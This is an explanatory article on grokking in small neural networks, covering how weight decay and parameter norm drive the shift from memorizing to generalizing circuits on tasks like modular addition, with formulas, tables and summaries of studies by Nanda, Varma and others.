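# Weight decay, parameter norm and the removal of memorizing circuits in grokking

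## Grokking and weight decay: the background

Grokking is a delayed kind of learning that appears in some neural networks. The network first memorizes its training examples, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on them while doing little better than chance on examples it has not seen. As training continues on the same data, accuracy on the unseen examples also climbs to nearly 100%, but much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many steps. A leading explanation of why the network keeps changing after it fits its training data almost perfectly involves weight decay, a routine training setting that shrinks every weight (every adjustable number in the network) by a small fraction at each step.

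### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ was a fixed operation such as addition or division modulo 97, or the composition of two permutations of five objects. Each number was represented by an abstract symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so the network had to learn the structure from the equations alone. The researchers hid part of each operation's table and tested whether the network could fill in the blanks, which they compared to solving a Sudoku.

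Their best-known run used division modulo 97 with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. The run had no weight decay, which any explanation based on weight decay has to account for. Power and colleagues left out weight decay, and raised the number of steps to a million, to show how late generalization can begin.

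The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. With a large training set, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, but near the smallest set that still allowed generalization, test accuracy rose much later. On the permutation task, with 25–30% of the table in training, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase across that range. The time needed to fit the training data barely changed. The network never generalized on some operations. It failed on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when trained on 95% of the table.

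Power and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the amount of data needed, again on the permutation task and with 100,000 steps per run. They tried dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), noise in the weights or the updates, several learning rates, and weight decay. Weight decay worked best, cutting the data needed by more than half compared with most of the alternatives. A variant that pulled the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. They concluded that near-zero weights suit such tasks, but that this explains only part of the benefit, an early hint that the size of the weights may not be the only factor.

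### The modular addition task

Most later experiments use the same task. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 112, the network must predict (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to train on some of them and test on all the rest. Random guessing gives an accuracy just under 1%.

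The standard version comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), who analyzed the trained networks to see how they add in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and used all of those pairs at every step, so one epoch (one pass through the data) was one step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. They divided the run into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, when the memorized solution disappears. They also left out normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. Without these layers, larger weights generally produce larger outputs, which makes the role of weight size much easier to follow.

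Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularizer (a method of limiting overfitting). Differences in the task, the share of the table used for training and the length of the runs may explain the apparent contradiction with the million-step run by Power and colleagues.

Later papers vary this setup. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) kept the task and almost the same network but changed the number of training pairs. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) mostly switched weight decay off. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) used the much smaller modulus 31. In the table, λ is the strength of weight decay, Adam and SGD are standard training algorithms, and AdamW is Adam with weight decay built in.

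| Experiment | Task | Share of pairs used for training | Network | Algorithm and λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, best-known run | division mod 97 | 50% | two-layer transformer | Adam, λ = 0 |
| Nanda and colleagues | addition mod 113 | 30% | one-layer transformer | AdamW, λ = 1 |
| Varma and colleagues | addition mod 113 | varied | one-layer transformer | AdamW, λ = 1 unless varied |
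| Prieto and colleagues | addition mod 113 | mostly 40% | two-hidden-layer network or one-layer transformer | AdamW or SGD, mostly λ = 0 |
| Barron and colleagues | addition mod 31 | 50% | one-layer transformer | AdamW, λ = 1 |

The modulus matters because it sets the size of the table. With p = 31 the table has only 961 entries, and a network may memorize a table that small about as easily as it learns the general rule. Definitions of the delay also vary. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), which covers moduli from 29 to 97, counts memorization as complete at 99% training accuracy and grokking at 90% test accuracy.

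### Why the loss keeps falling after accuracy is perfect

For each pair, the network produces 113 numbers, one score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. The answer with the highest logit is the prediction, and accuracy depends on nothing else. Training, however, works on a finer quantity. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss is the average, over the D training examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer:

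L = −(1/D) Σ log( exp(o_correct) / Σ_y exp(o_y) )

Here o_y is the logit for answer y, the outer sum runs over the training examples, and the inner sum runs over all 113 answers. For a single example, Barron and colleagues write the same loss as log(1 + e^(−m)), where m, the logit margin, is the correct logit minus log Σ exp(o_y) over the wrong answers. The margin is a smoothed version of the difference between the correct logit and the largest wrong one.

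If the correct logit is 10 and the 112 wrong ones are all 0, the prediction is right and the loss is about 0.005. Doubling every logit leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the loss to about 0.0000002, roughly what Nanda and colleagues measured on unseen pairs at the end of their main run. Varma and colleagues prove more generally that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss. In the rewritten loss, each wrong answer contributes e raised to the difference (wrong logit − correct logit). With perfect accuracy, all these differences are negative, and multiplying them by a number above 1 makes them more negative, so every contribution shrinks.

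The loss therefore never reaches zero and always has some way left to fall. The simplest way for a network to enlarge its logits is to enlarge its weights. In a network of κ layers with ReLU units (which pass positive signals on and block negative ones) and no added constants, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. The usual measure of overall size is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

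‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … )

where θ is the list of all the weights. Researchers sometimes take the norm over the whole network and sometimes over one matrix inside it, and the two can move differently.

Prieto and colleagues measured this pressure directly and found that, after their networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates lined up largely with the direction that scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any predictions. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that, for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, plain gradient descent not only grows the weights but also turns them, extremely slowly, towards the boundary with the widest margin. Training after perfect accuracy can therefore improve a model even without a penalty on the size of its weights.

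### Weight decay as the opposing force

Weight decay pushes the other way, and it comes in two forms. The older one adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the squared norm (an L2 penalty):

L_total = L + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The penalty adds λθ to the gradient, the vector that gives the slope of the loss for each weight. With learning rate η, which sets the size of a step, plain gradient descent then becomes

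θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L

so each step first shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ and then follows the loss downhill. Here the penalty and the shrinking are the same thing.

With Adam they are not. Adam keeps a running average a of each weight's gradient and a running average s of its square, and divides one by the root of the other, so that weights with large and small gradients take steps of similar size. If the penalty is part of the loss, λθ goes into both averages and through the division too:

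θ ← θ − η · a/(√s + ε), with a and s computed from ∇L + λθ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that weights with a history of large gradients then shrink less than the others. They proved that no choice of penalty strength makes the two forms equivalent for an algorithm that rescales gradients in this way. Their remedy, AdamW, keeps the shrinking outside the division:

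θ ← θ − η · a/(√s + ε) − ηλθ, with a and s computed from ∇L alone

Every weight now loses the same fraction per step, regardless of its past gradients. (Loshchilov and Hutter defined λ as the fraction lost per step, without the factor η; the version above is in common use.) *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that even momentum, a simpler addition to gradient descent that carries part of each step into the next, breaks the equivalence.

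The difference matters for grokking because most of a grokking run takes place after the loss gradient has almost vanished. In the penalty form, Adam's division then acts on little besides the penalty, so each weight shrinks by a roughly fixed amount per step. In AdamW, each weight shrinks by a fixed fraction, which is 0.1% at the usual settings for modular addition (η = 0.001 and λ = 1). At that rate, a weight that the loss gradient no longer maintains falls to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps and to almost nothing in 10,000. This decay is strong compared with language model training, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical.

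Barron and colleagues calculated where the loss gradient and weight decay balance under AdamW. As the margin m grows, the loss gradient shrinks like e^(−m), but Adam's normalization keeps the steps from shrinking with it until the gradient falls below ε. The steps then get smaller until weight decay balances them. The margin should level off near log(1/ε), about 18.4 at the default ε of 10⁻⁸. On addition modulo 31, with a loss function corrected for rounding errors, it settled near 18 when λ was 1. With λ = 0, on a different task, it kept climbing. The same calculation shows that AdamW near its resting point behaves like an L2 penalty of strength ελ, which at the default ε is a hundred million times weaker than the nominal λ. Varma and colleagues state their theory in the penalty form but train with AdamW, so comparing the theory with experiments requires some care.

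A network with too little weight decay keeps memorizing, while too much makes it lose even its fit to the training data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers this range with 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and the penalty form of weight decay. In its four worked examples, a run with λ near 0.00003 memorized and stayed in that state, one near 0.0001 grokked after 8,300 updates, one near 0.001 learned the training data and then lost it, and a fourth never fitted the data. The learning rates also differed, so λ alone does not explain the outcomes. Grokking occurred even though these runs used squared error, which gives each output a fixed target and so avoids the endless logit growth possible with cross-entropy.

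### The explanation under examination

A circuit is a part of a network's internal computation that maps inputs to logits by one method. The term comes from a research programme that Chris Olah and colleagues began in 2020 to explain networks in terms of understandable parts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace today's work on the inner mechanisms of networks to that programme. A memorizing circuit fits the training examples one by one and fails on unseen ones, while a generalizing circuit computes the rule itself and so is right on both.

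In Varma and colleagues' explanation, a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can both fit the training data. The network learns the memorizing circuit faster, so test accuracy is poor at first. The generalizing circuit produces logits of the same size with smaller weights than the memorizing circuit does. Under weight decay, strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one can therefore lower the sum of loss and penalty further, and training slowly moves in that direction. Test accuracy rises once the memorizing circuit is too weak to cause wrong answers on unseen pairs.

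Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already offered a simpler account based only on the weight norm. Training loss plotted against this norm is L-shaped and test loss is U-shaped, so a network whose weights are too large can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on the test data. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) still calls weight decay central to every account of the transition, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses it to explain why networks trained by some learning rules grok while others stop at memorization.

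Grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues saw it in a run with λ = 0, and Prieto and colleagues produced it without any regularization while the norm of the weights increased. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that some other effect of gradient descent favours the generalizing circuit when weight decay is absent. It is therefore an open question whether their explanation holds even on the small tasks it was made for and, if it does, whether smaller weights cause the change to generalization or only accompany it.

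In large-scale pretraining, a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. It trains on most of its data only once, never gets close to zero loss, and contains normalization layers that change what the size of a weight means. Varma and colleagues expect circuits in such a model to differ widely in how fast they form and how much weight they need, with no clean split into two groups. They add that their measure of efficiency is not well defined for a model that never fits its training data perfectly.

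## How memorization is removed during training

The efficiency explanation assumes that a grokking network holds two circuits at once and that one displaces the other. Accuracy curves cannot confirm this because they show only the whole network's accuracy. To study the circuits separately, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a fully trained network adds, then looked for traces of that method at every earlier stage of its training.

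### Addition as rotation

Imagine a clock face with 113 hours instead of 12. To add 50 to 100, start at 100 and move the hand forward 50 hours, past the top and on to 37. Nobody has to take a remainder, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started. The one-layer transformer learned to add in much the same way, on five clock faces at once. On each face, going from one number to the next turns the hand through the angle

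w_k = 2πk/113

where the whole number k, the frequency, is how many full turns the hand makes as the number goes from 0 to 113. In the main run the network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies.

The embedding, the network's first matrix, replaces each input symbol with a list of 128 numbers. After training, these lists encode the position of the hand as the cosine and sine of an angle, which is α = w_k a for the first input and β = w_k b for the second. The attention layer and the 512 neurons that follow it multiply these values together to get the position after both rotations:

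cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The last two matrices then turn the hand back by the angle γ = w_k c for each possible answer c,

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

and add up the results for the five frequencies. The total is the logit for c.

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, the hand is back at zero and every cosine equals 1, the largest value it can have. A single frequency would barely separate right from wrong. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 gives the correct answer, 37, a value of 1 and the wrong answer 45 a value of 0.998. Adding the other four frequencies opens up the gap:

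| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The real network gives the five waves unequal weights, so its logits are not exactly these sums, but a weighted sum of the waves accounts for 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing everything except the key frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the key frequencies from the neurons' signal, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights learned the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

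### Restricted and excluded loss

A network that adds by rotation puts the useful signal in its logits into a few frequencies, while a network that has stored some 3,830 separate answers should spread them over all the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues based two measures on this difference. Both use a Fourier transform, which rewrites the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b.

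The restricted loss is the loss computed after deleting every wave except a constant and those that carry the key frequencies. This isolates the generalizing circuit, so a low restricted loss means that the circuit could do the task if the rest of the network didn't interfere.

The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs alone after deleting only the key frequencies. This deletion isolates the memorizing circuit. The excluded loss stays low while stored answers are enough to fit the training pairs, and it rises as the model comes to rely on rotation to fit them.

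Both measures can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies are identified from the final network. Researchers can use them to trace how a run developed but not to predict when it will grok, a limitation that Nanda and colleagues acknowledge.

### The three phases

**Memorization** lasts until about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while test loss and restricted loss stay high. The network fits its training pairs without using the frequencies it will later rely on.

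**Circuit formation** runs from epoch 1,400 to about 9,400. Training and test loss both stay flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, which means that the network is moving from recalling stored answers to computing them with rotations while still getting the training pairs right. The sum of squared weights over the whole network falls smoothly. Keeping only the key frequencies already improves accuracy in this phase, so a working general circuit exists well before test accuracy jumps, but noise from the rest of the network masks it.

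Cleanup runs from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The excluded loss levels off, the restricted loss keeps falling, and the sum of squared weights drops sharply. The embedding and output weights quickly concentrate on a few frequencies. The sudden drop in test loss that is seen as grokking happens in this phase, about 8,000 epochs after the general circuit began to form.

The name "cleanup" is slightly misleading, because the excluded loss rises during circuit formation and stays flat during cleanup. This suggests that by epoch 9,400 the stored answers had already stopped being a workable way to fit the training pairs. Cleanup seems to remove a remnant of memorization that is too weak to answer the training pairs by itself but strong enough to cause errors on unseen pairs. The restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, so the general circuit is also still improving. Both changes probably contribute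 to the jump in test accuracy, but these curves don't show how much each contributes.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. Squared weights fell during both later phases, which fits that explanation but is only a correlation. A run with λ = 0 gives somewhat stronger support, since its excluded loss never rose and the general circuit seems not to have formed. All five runs at the standard settings finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the two later phases varied between runs.

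### Splitting the logits

Varma and colleagues measured the two circuits without having to find the key frequencies first. They list a network's logits for every pair and every answer, which makes a vector of 113³, or about 1.4 million, numbers. Rotation can produce only certain patterns in this vector, one per frequency. The pattern for frequency k has the value cos(w_k(a + b − c)) at the position for inputs a and b and answer c, and there are 56 distinct patterns. Varma and colleagues project the vector onto all 56, call the result the trigonometric logits, and assign everything else to memorization:

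memorization logits = all logits − trigonometric logits

As a measure of each circuit's strength, they take its share of the correct answer's logit.

Varma and colleagues defined the memorizing circuit as what remains after subtracting the generalizing circuit, because they did not know what algorithm it uses and so had no pattern to look for. They assumed that only these two families of circuits matter for the loss. They also note that "memorization" covers at least two methods, one that stores every ordered pair separately and one that gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer.

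*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) provides evidence for the second method. Before its two-layer transformer grokked modular addition, test accuracy was already above chance, and it matched the share of test pairs that appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero. So the early circuit for addition already contains a small piece of the rule, that order doesn't matter, and calling it memorization is a simplification.

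Varma and colleagues followed one randomly picked run through their measure:

| Step | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 200 | Training accuracy was perfect, test loss had risen, and the parameter norm of the whole network was at its peak |
| 200 to 1,500 | Both circuits' correct logits grew while the norm fell, and the trigonometric one overtook the other |
| 3,500 | Test loss began to fall |
| 6,000 | The network generalized well |

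The researchers were a little surprised that both logits grew while the norm fell. They suggest that gradient descent was discarding weights that served no purpose. After step 4,000 the memorization logit was already near zero and the trigonometric one was shrinking, yet test loss kept falling. They attribute this to training still removing wrong logits on unseen pairs, which the measure does not track. This fits the run by Nanda and colleagues, in which the excluded loss levelled off and the stored answers also seemed to stop mattering for the training pairs before they stopped harming predictions on other pairs.

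Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude. On the training pairs both circuits favour the correct answer, so their logits are correlated and the projection picks up some of the memorized signal. It therefore tends to overestimate the generalizing circuit and underestimate the memorizing one. In some of their runs the memorizing circuit even had large negative logits for the correct answer, which it is supposed to favour. The measure also ignores the logits of the wrong answers, although the loss depends on the correct logit's lead over them. Because of these flaws, the "near zero" memorization logit at step 4,000 could partly be an artefact of the subtraction. The order of events is more reliable than the exact steps, since a separate measure, the excluded loss, also places the shift towards rotation before the fall in test loss.

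### The same pattern on other tasks

Modular addition is one of a large family of problems of combining elements of a group. A group is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as the rotations of a polygon or the rearrangements of a row of objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on the combination tables of seven groups. Their main case was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the order of the two operations matters, so swapping them does not help a network. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention on 40% of the table for 250,000 epochs, at λ = 1.

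They proposed that the network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the two input matrices. It then scores each possible answer by multiplying this product by the inverse of the answer's matrix and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is largest for the right answer. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the rotation method is a special case.

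The same three phases occurred, but much more slowly. Memorization ended around epoch 2,000, circuit formation lasted until about 87,000 and cleanup until about 120,000. The sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorization, fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply in cleanup. The phases were less distinct than on addition. One component of the final circuit, which tracks only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, appeared around epoch 250, while the network was still memorizing. The main component, built from four-by-four matrices, appeared only around epoch 50,000.

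Across all seven groups, deleting the proposed circuit raised the training loss to roughly 6 or more, so the networks depended on it. Keeping only that circuit gave mixed results. For rearrangements of five objects, the resulting restricted loss was below the ordinary test loss, as it was for Nanda and colleagues. For transformers on addition modulo 118, it averaged 0.26 over four runs, against a test loss of about 0.0000002. A single bad run could account for that average, but in these cases the proposed circuit did not work well alone.

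Merrill and colleagues found a similar changeover on a task with no group structure. Each input was a row of 40 values, all +1 or −1, and the label was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three positions mattered from 1,000 training examples. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained using SGD with λ = 0.01. To find which neurons determined the predictions, they removed neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, until the predictions changed. The network needed a large share of its neurons before grokking and only 6 or 8 afterwards, depending on the run. They proved that a network can compute the product with 8 neurons, one for each combination of the three values, or with a design that uses only 6. They suspect that the trained networks do something like one of these.

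The neurons that eventually took over had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before test accuracy jumped. Their norm then grew quickly while the rest of the network decayed. The neurons that had been active during memorization grew a little, then died out. The two groups compete, as on modular addition, but there is no obvious long period in which the general circuit strengthens before test accuracy improves. The tasks may really differ in this way, or the norm may not reveal such a period, because it measures a neuron's size and not what it computes. Nanda and colleagues could detect their hidden phase only because they knew the algorithm.

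### Wrong labels as a marker for memorization

All of these studies identify the memorizing circuit indirectly, as whatever the general method does not explain. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) randomly mislabelled some of the training data. A network can match these wrong labels only by storing them, so its accuracy on the mislabelled examples measures memorization directly.

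In one experiment, a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons was trained on half the table for addition modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned the rule and also memorized the wrong labels, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on both the test pairs and the training pairs.

To see whether different neurons did the two jobs, Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how far its weights concentrate on a single frequency. They split a neuron's weights into waves of strength û_j and computed the inverse participation ratio, a quantity borrowed from physics:

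IPR = Σ|û_j|⁴ / (Σ|û_j|²)²

Each neuron's score for how concentrated its weights are runs from 1/97, for weights spread evenly over all frequencies, to 1, for weights on a single frequency. The neurons fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster. Removing them one at a time, starting with the lowest scores, destroyed accuracy on the mislabelled pairs but left accuracy on the correctly labelled and test pairs high. When removal started with the highest scores, test accuracy fell and the network went on reproducing the wrong labels. This is the cleanest evidence in this group of papers that the memorizing and general circuits can occupy separate parts of a network, but it comes from a small network with a squaring activation, which makes the general solution unusually easy to recognize.

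Weight decay left no neurons in the low-scoring cluster. At λ = 5 the network memorized only some of the wrong labels. At λ = 15 it memorized none of them and gave the true answers instead, so it scored about 65% on its training set and 100% on the test set. At λ = 20 it learned the rule, then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero. The learning rate was 0.01, so at λ = 15 each step removed about 15% of every weight, compared with 0.1% in the run by Nanda and colleagues. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output using statistics from the current batch of examples, also suppressed the wrong labels, but it kept the low-scoring neurons and reduced their output.

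In the runs with regularization, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training and test sets. Training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65% only afterwards, as the network unlearned the wrong labels. In the run with no weight decay, the memorizing neurons remained. A network therefore does not always need to remove memorization before it generalizes. Its general circuit only has to influence the output on unseen pairs more strongly than the stored answers do. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, this may have happened only once weight decay had weakened the memorizing circuit.

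## Why the generalizing circuit needs less norm

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, whichever circuit the weight belongs to. Varma and colleagues attribute its uneven effect on the two circuits to a difference in efficiency, meaning how large the logits are that a circuit produces with a given parameter norm. In their account, the loss gradient strengthens both circuits while weight decay weakens them. The gradient strengthens the more efficient circuit more, and weight decay weakens it less, so it settles at a greater strength.

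### Three ingredients

In their theory, three conditions are together enough to produce grokking: the task allows both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and it forms more slowly.

Grokking requires all three conditions. Without a generalizing circuit, test accuracy could never rise. If the generalizing circuit needed more norm than the memorizing one, nothing would push the network away from memorization. If both circuits formed at the same speed, the network would generalize as soon as it fitted its training data.

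Parts of this idea predate the efficiency paper. Liu and colleagues credit Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote that paper, with suggesting in 2021 that general solutions reach a lower loss than overfitted ones and so give training a signal to follow. Nanda and colleagues sketched a similar view in an appendix.

The closest forerunner is *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023), which describes a network as a set of patterns, meaning the separate methods it uses to classify different inputs. In this model, the amount of training data each pattern classifies grows along an S-shaped curve with its own speed and ceiling. The paper uses three patterns: a fast heuristic that generalizes, a fairly fast pattern that overfits, and a slow pattern that generalizes well and that training ultimately favors.

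When the heuristic is weak and the slow pattern can classify everything, the model produces grokking. When the heuristic is good and the slow pattern is only partly successful, it produces double descent, in which test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again. In a real example, a network trained on division modulo 97 learns early that 0 divided by anything is 0. This heuristic causes a small bump in test accuracy long before grokking.

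Davies and colleagues did not explain why training favors the slow pattern. They speculated that weight decay speeds up generalization by hindering memorization, but their own runs can't have depended much on weight decay. At their typical settings of η = 0.001 and λ = 0.00001, weight decay in the common form of AdamW shrinks each weight by about 0.4% over 400,000 steps. Varma and colleagues proposed that training favors efficiency, which researchers can measure.

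Davies and colleagues also saw a delayed improvement when they made the network wider instead of training it longer. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) later extended the idea of competition between circuits to model size, and used it to derive double descent when training data are scarce.

### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that the three conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model that contains almost nothing else. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table that gives one of 113 possible answers a score of 1 and all the others 0. Both tables are right on the training inputs. On the test inputs the generalizing table is still right, while the memorizing table picks a wrong answer with the same confidence. Training can change only the strengths of the two tables, w_G and w_M:

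logit for y = w_G · o_G(y) + w_M · o_M(y)

Here o_G(y) and o_M(y) are the scores that the two tables give to answer y. On a training example, the correct answer gets a logit of w_G + w_M. On a test example, the correct answer gets w_G and one wrong answer gets w_M.

To control how fast each circuit forms, they wrote each circuit's strength as a product of two numbers and trained both by gradient descent. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other number, so a pair that starts close to zero grows slowly. In both circuits one number starts at 0. The other starts at 1 in the memorizing circuit but at 0.005 in the generalizing circuit, so the generalizing circuit's first step is 200 times smaller.

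Efficiency enters through a norm P that they set by hand for each table, which is the parameter norm the circuit needs at a strength of 1. For other strengths they relied on the fact that a ReLU network's outputs grow as the power κ of its weights, and assumed that a circuit of strength w needs a norm of w^(1/κ) · P. The total loss is then

L_total = L(w_G + w_M) + (λ/2) · [ (w_G^(1/κ) P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) P_M)² ]

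where L is the ordinary training loss. (They wrote the penalty in the simulation without the factor ½, which does not affect how the two circuits share the work.) With λ = 0.005 and κ = 1.2, they ran three versions:

| Version | P_G | P_M | Starting factor, generalizing | Starting factor, memorizing | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | falls after a delay |
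| Generalizing table less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | stays high |
| Equal speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | falls together with training loss |

In the full version, the memorizing table dominated at first. The generalizing table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, and the total norm fell as this table became dominant. Neither altered version produced grokking.

This simulation is good evidence that the theory is consistent but weak evidence about real networks, because Varma and colleagues chose the efficiencies and speeds themselves. They present it as a check on the three ingredients and do not claim that it predicts the numbers in real runs.

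### How weight decay divides the work

Whether the less efficient circuit should disappear completely or only shrink depends on κ, as Varma and colleagues prove.

Suppose that several circuits produce identical logits on the training data. The training loss then depends only on their total strength, W = w_1 + w_2 + …, so moving strength from one circuit to another changes only the penalty. The best division of W therefore has the smallest total squared norm.

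Circuit i adds (λ/2) P_i² w_i^(2/κ) to the penalty. The cost of making it slightly stronger is the slope of this expression:

cost of extra strength = (λ/κ) · P_i² · w_i^((2−κ)/κ)

If κ is below 2, the exponent on w_i is positive. The first bit of strength costs almost nothing, and each further bit costs more, so using every circuit at least a little is cheaper than relying on one. The division is at its best when extra strength costs the same in every circuit, since otherwise moving some strength from a costly circuit to a cheap one would lower the penalty. Setting the costs equal gives

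w_i ∝ P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ))

If κ is 2 or more, the exponent is zero or negative, and extra strength never gets more expensive as a circuit grows. Spreading strength over several circuits then wastes norm. For two circuits with P_G smaller than P_M, and some strength in the memorizing one,

P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ) > P_G² (w_G^(2/κ) + w_M^(2/κ)) ≥ P_G² (w_G + w_M)^(2/κ)

The second step holds because 2/κ is at most 1. The last expression is the norm penalty when the generalizing circuit has all the strength, so the memorizing circuit has zero strength in the best solution.

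The simulation has P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. The exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3, so the memorizing circuit is 2⁻³, or one eighth, as strong as the generalizing circuit. The table compares the best division of strength with two extremes, for 113 possible answers and a total strength of 9, which is close to the value that minimizes the loss plus the penalty at these settings.

| w_G | w_M | Total squared norm | Probability of correct answer, training example | Probability of correct answer, test example |
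|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 156 | 98.6% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 1 | 36 | 98.6% | 96% |
| 9 | 0 | 39 | 98.6% | 98.6% |

All three divisions fit the training data equally well. Moving from pure memorization to the best mixture cuts the squared norm by more than three quarters and changes the prediction on the test example from wrong to correct. With this mixture, the correct answer has a logit of 8 and the memorized wrong answer a logit of 1. Keeping a little memorization lowers the norm somewhat compared with pure generalization. It also slightly lowers the network's confidence on unseen examples, but it causes no errors.

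With the same two norms, the strength of the memorizing circuit relative to the generalizing circuit depends strongly on κ. It would be one quarter at κ = 1, one sixty-fourth at κ = 1.5 and zero for κ ≥ 2.

The formula also applies to the version in which the generalizing table was less efficient, with P_G = 4 and P_M = 2. The generalizing table should then end up with one eighth of the memorizing table's strength, but Varma and colleagues report that it never grew. The run probably stopped before it reached the optimum, where the generalizing table would still have been far too weak to correct the test predictions.

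The formula for each circuit's share of the total strength W does not contain the weight decay coefficient λ. Stronger weight decay lowers W but leaves the shares unchanged, as long as the network still fits its data. If the two norms were equal, each circuit would get half of W at any λ when κ is below 2, and the correct answer and the memorized wrong answer would tie on test examples.

### Why a lookup table gets more expensive

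In the simulation, the generalizing circuit is more efficient because the researchers designed it that way. They argue from the number of training examples, D, that it should also be more efficient in real networks.

Adding one example to a training set of D examples can't, on average, make a network trained with weight decay more efficient. If it did, the network trained on the larger set would also have been the better solution for the original D examples, with a similar loss and a smaller penalty, and training on those examples should have found it.

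If the first network already predicts the new example, its loss barely changes and it remains a good solution, so its efficiency stays the same. If it doesn't, the loss on the new example is high, and the network needs extra norm to reduce it.

A circuit that computes (a + b) mod 113 correctly predicts every new example, so the norm it needs should not depend on the training set size D. A memorizing circuit fails on nearly every new example, so it should need more norm to fit each one. Varma and colleagues later measured both norms in trained networks, and the results broadly fit this prediction.

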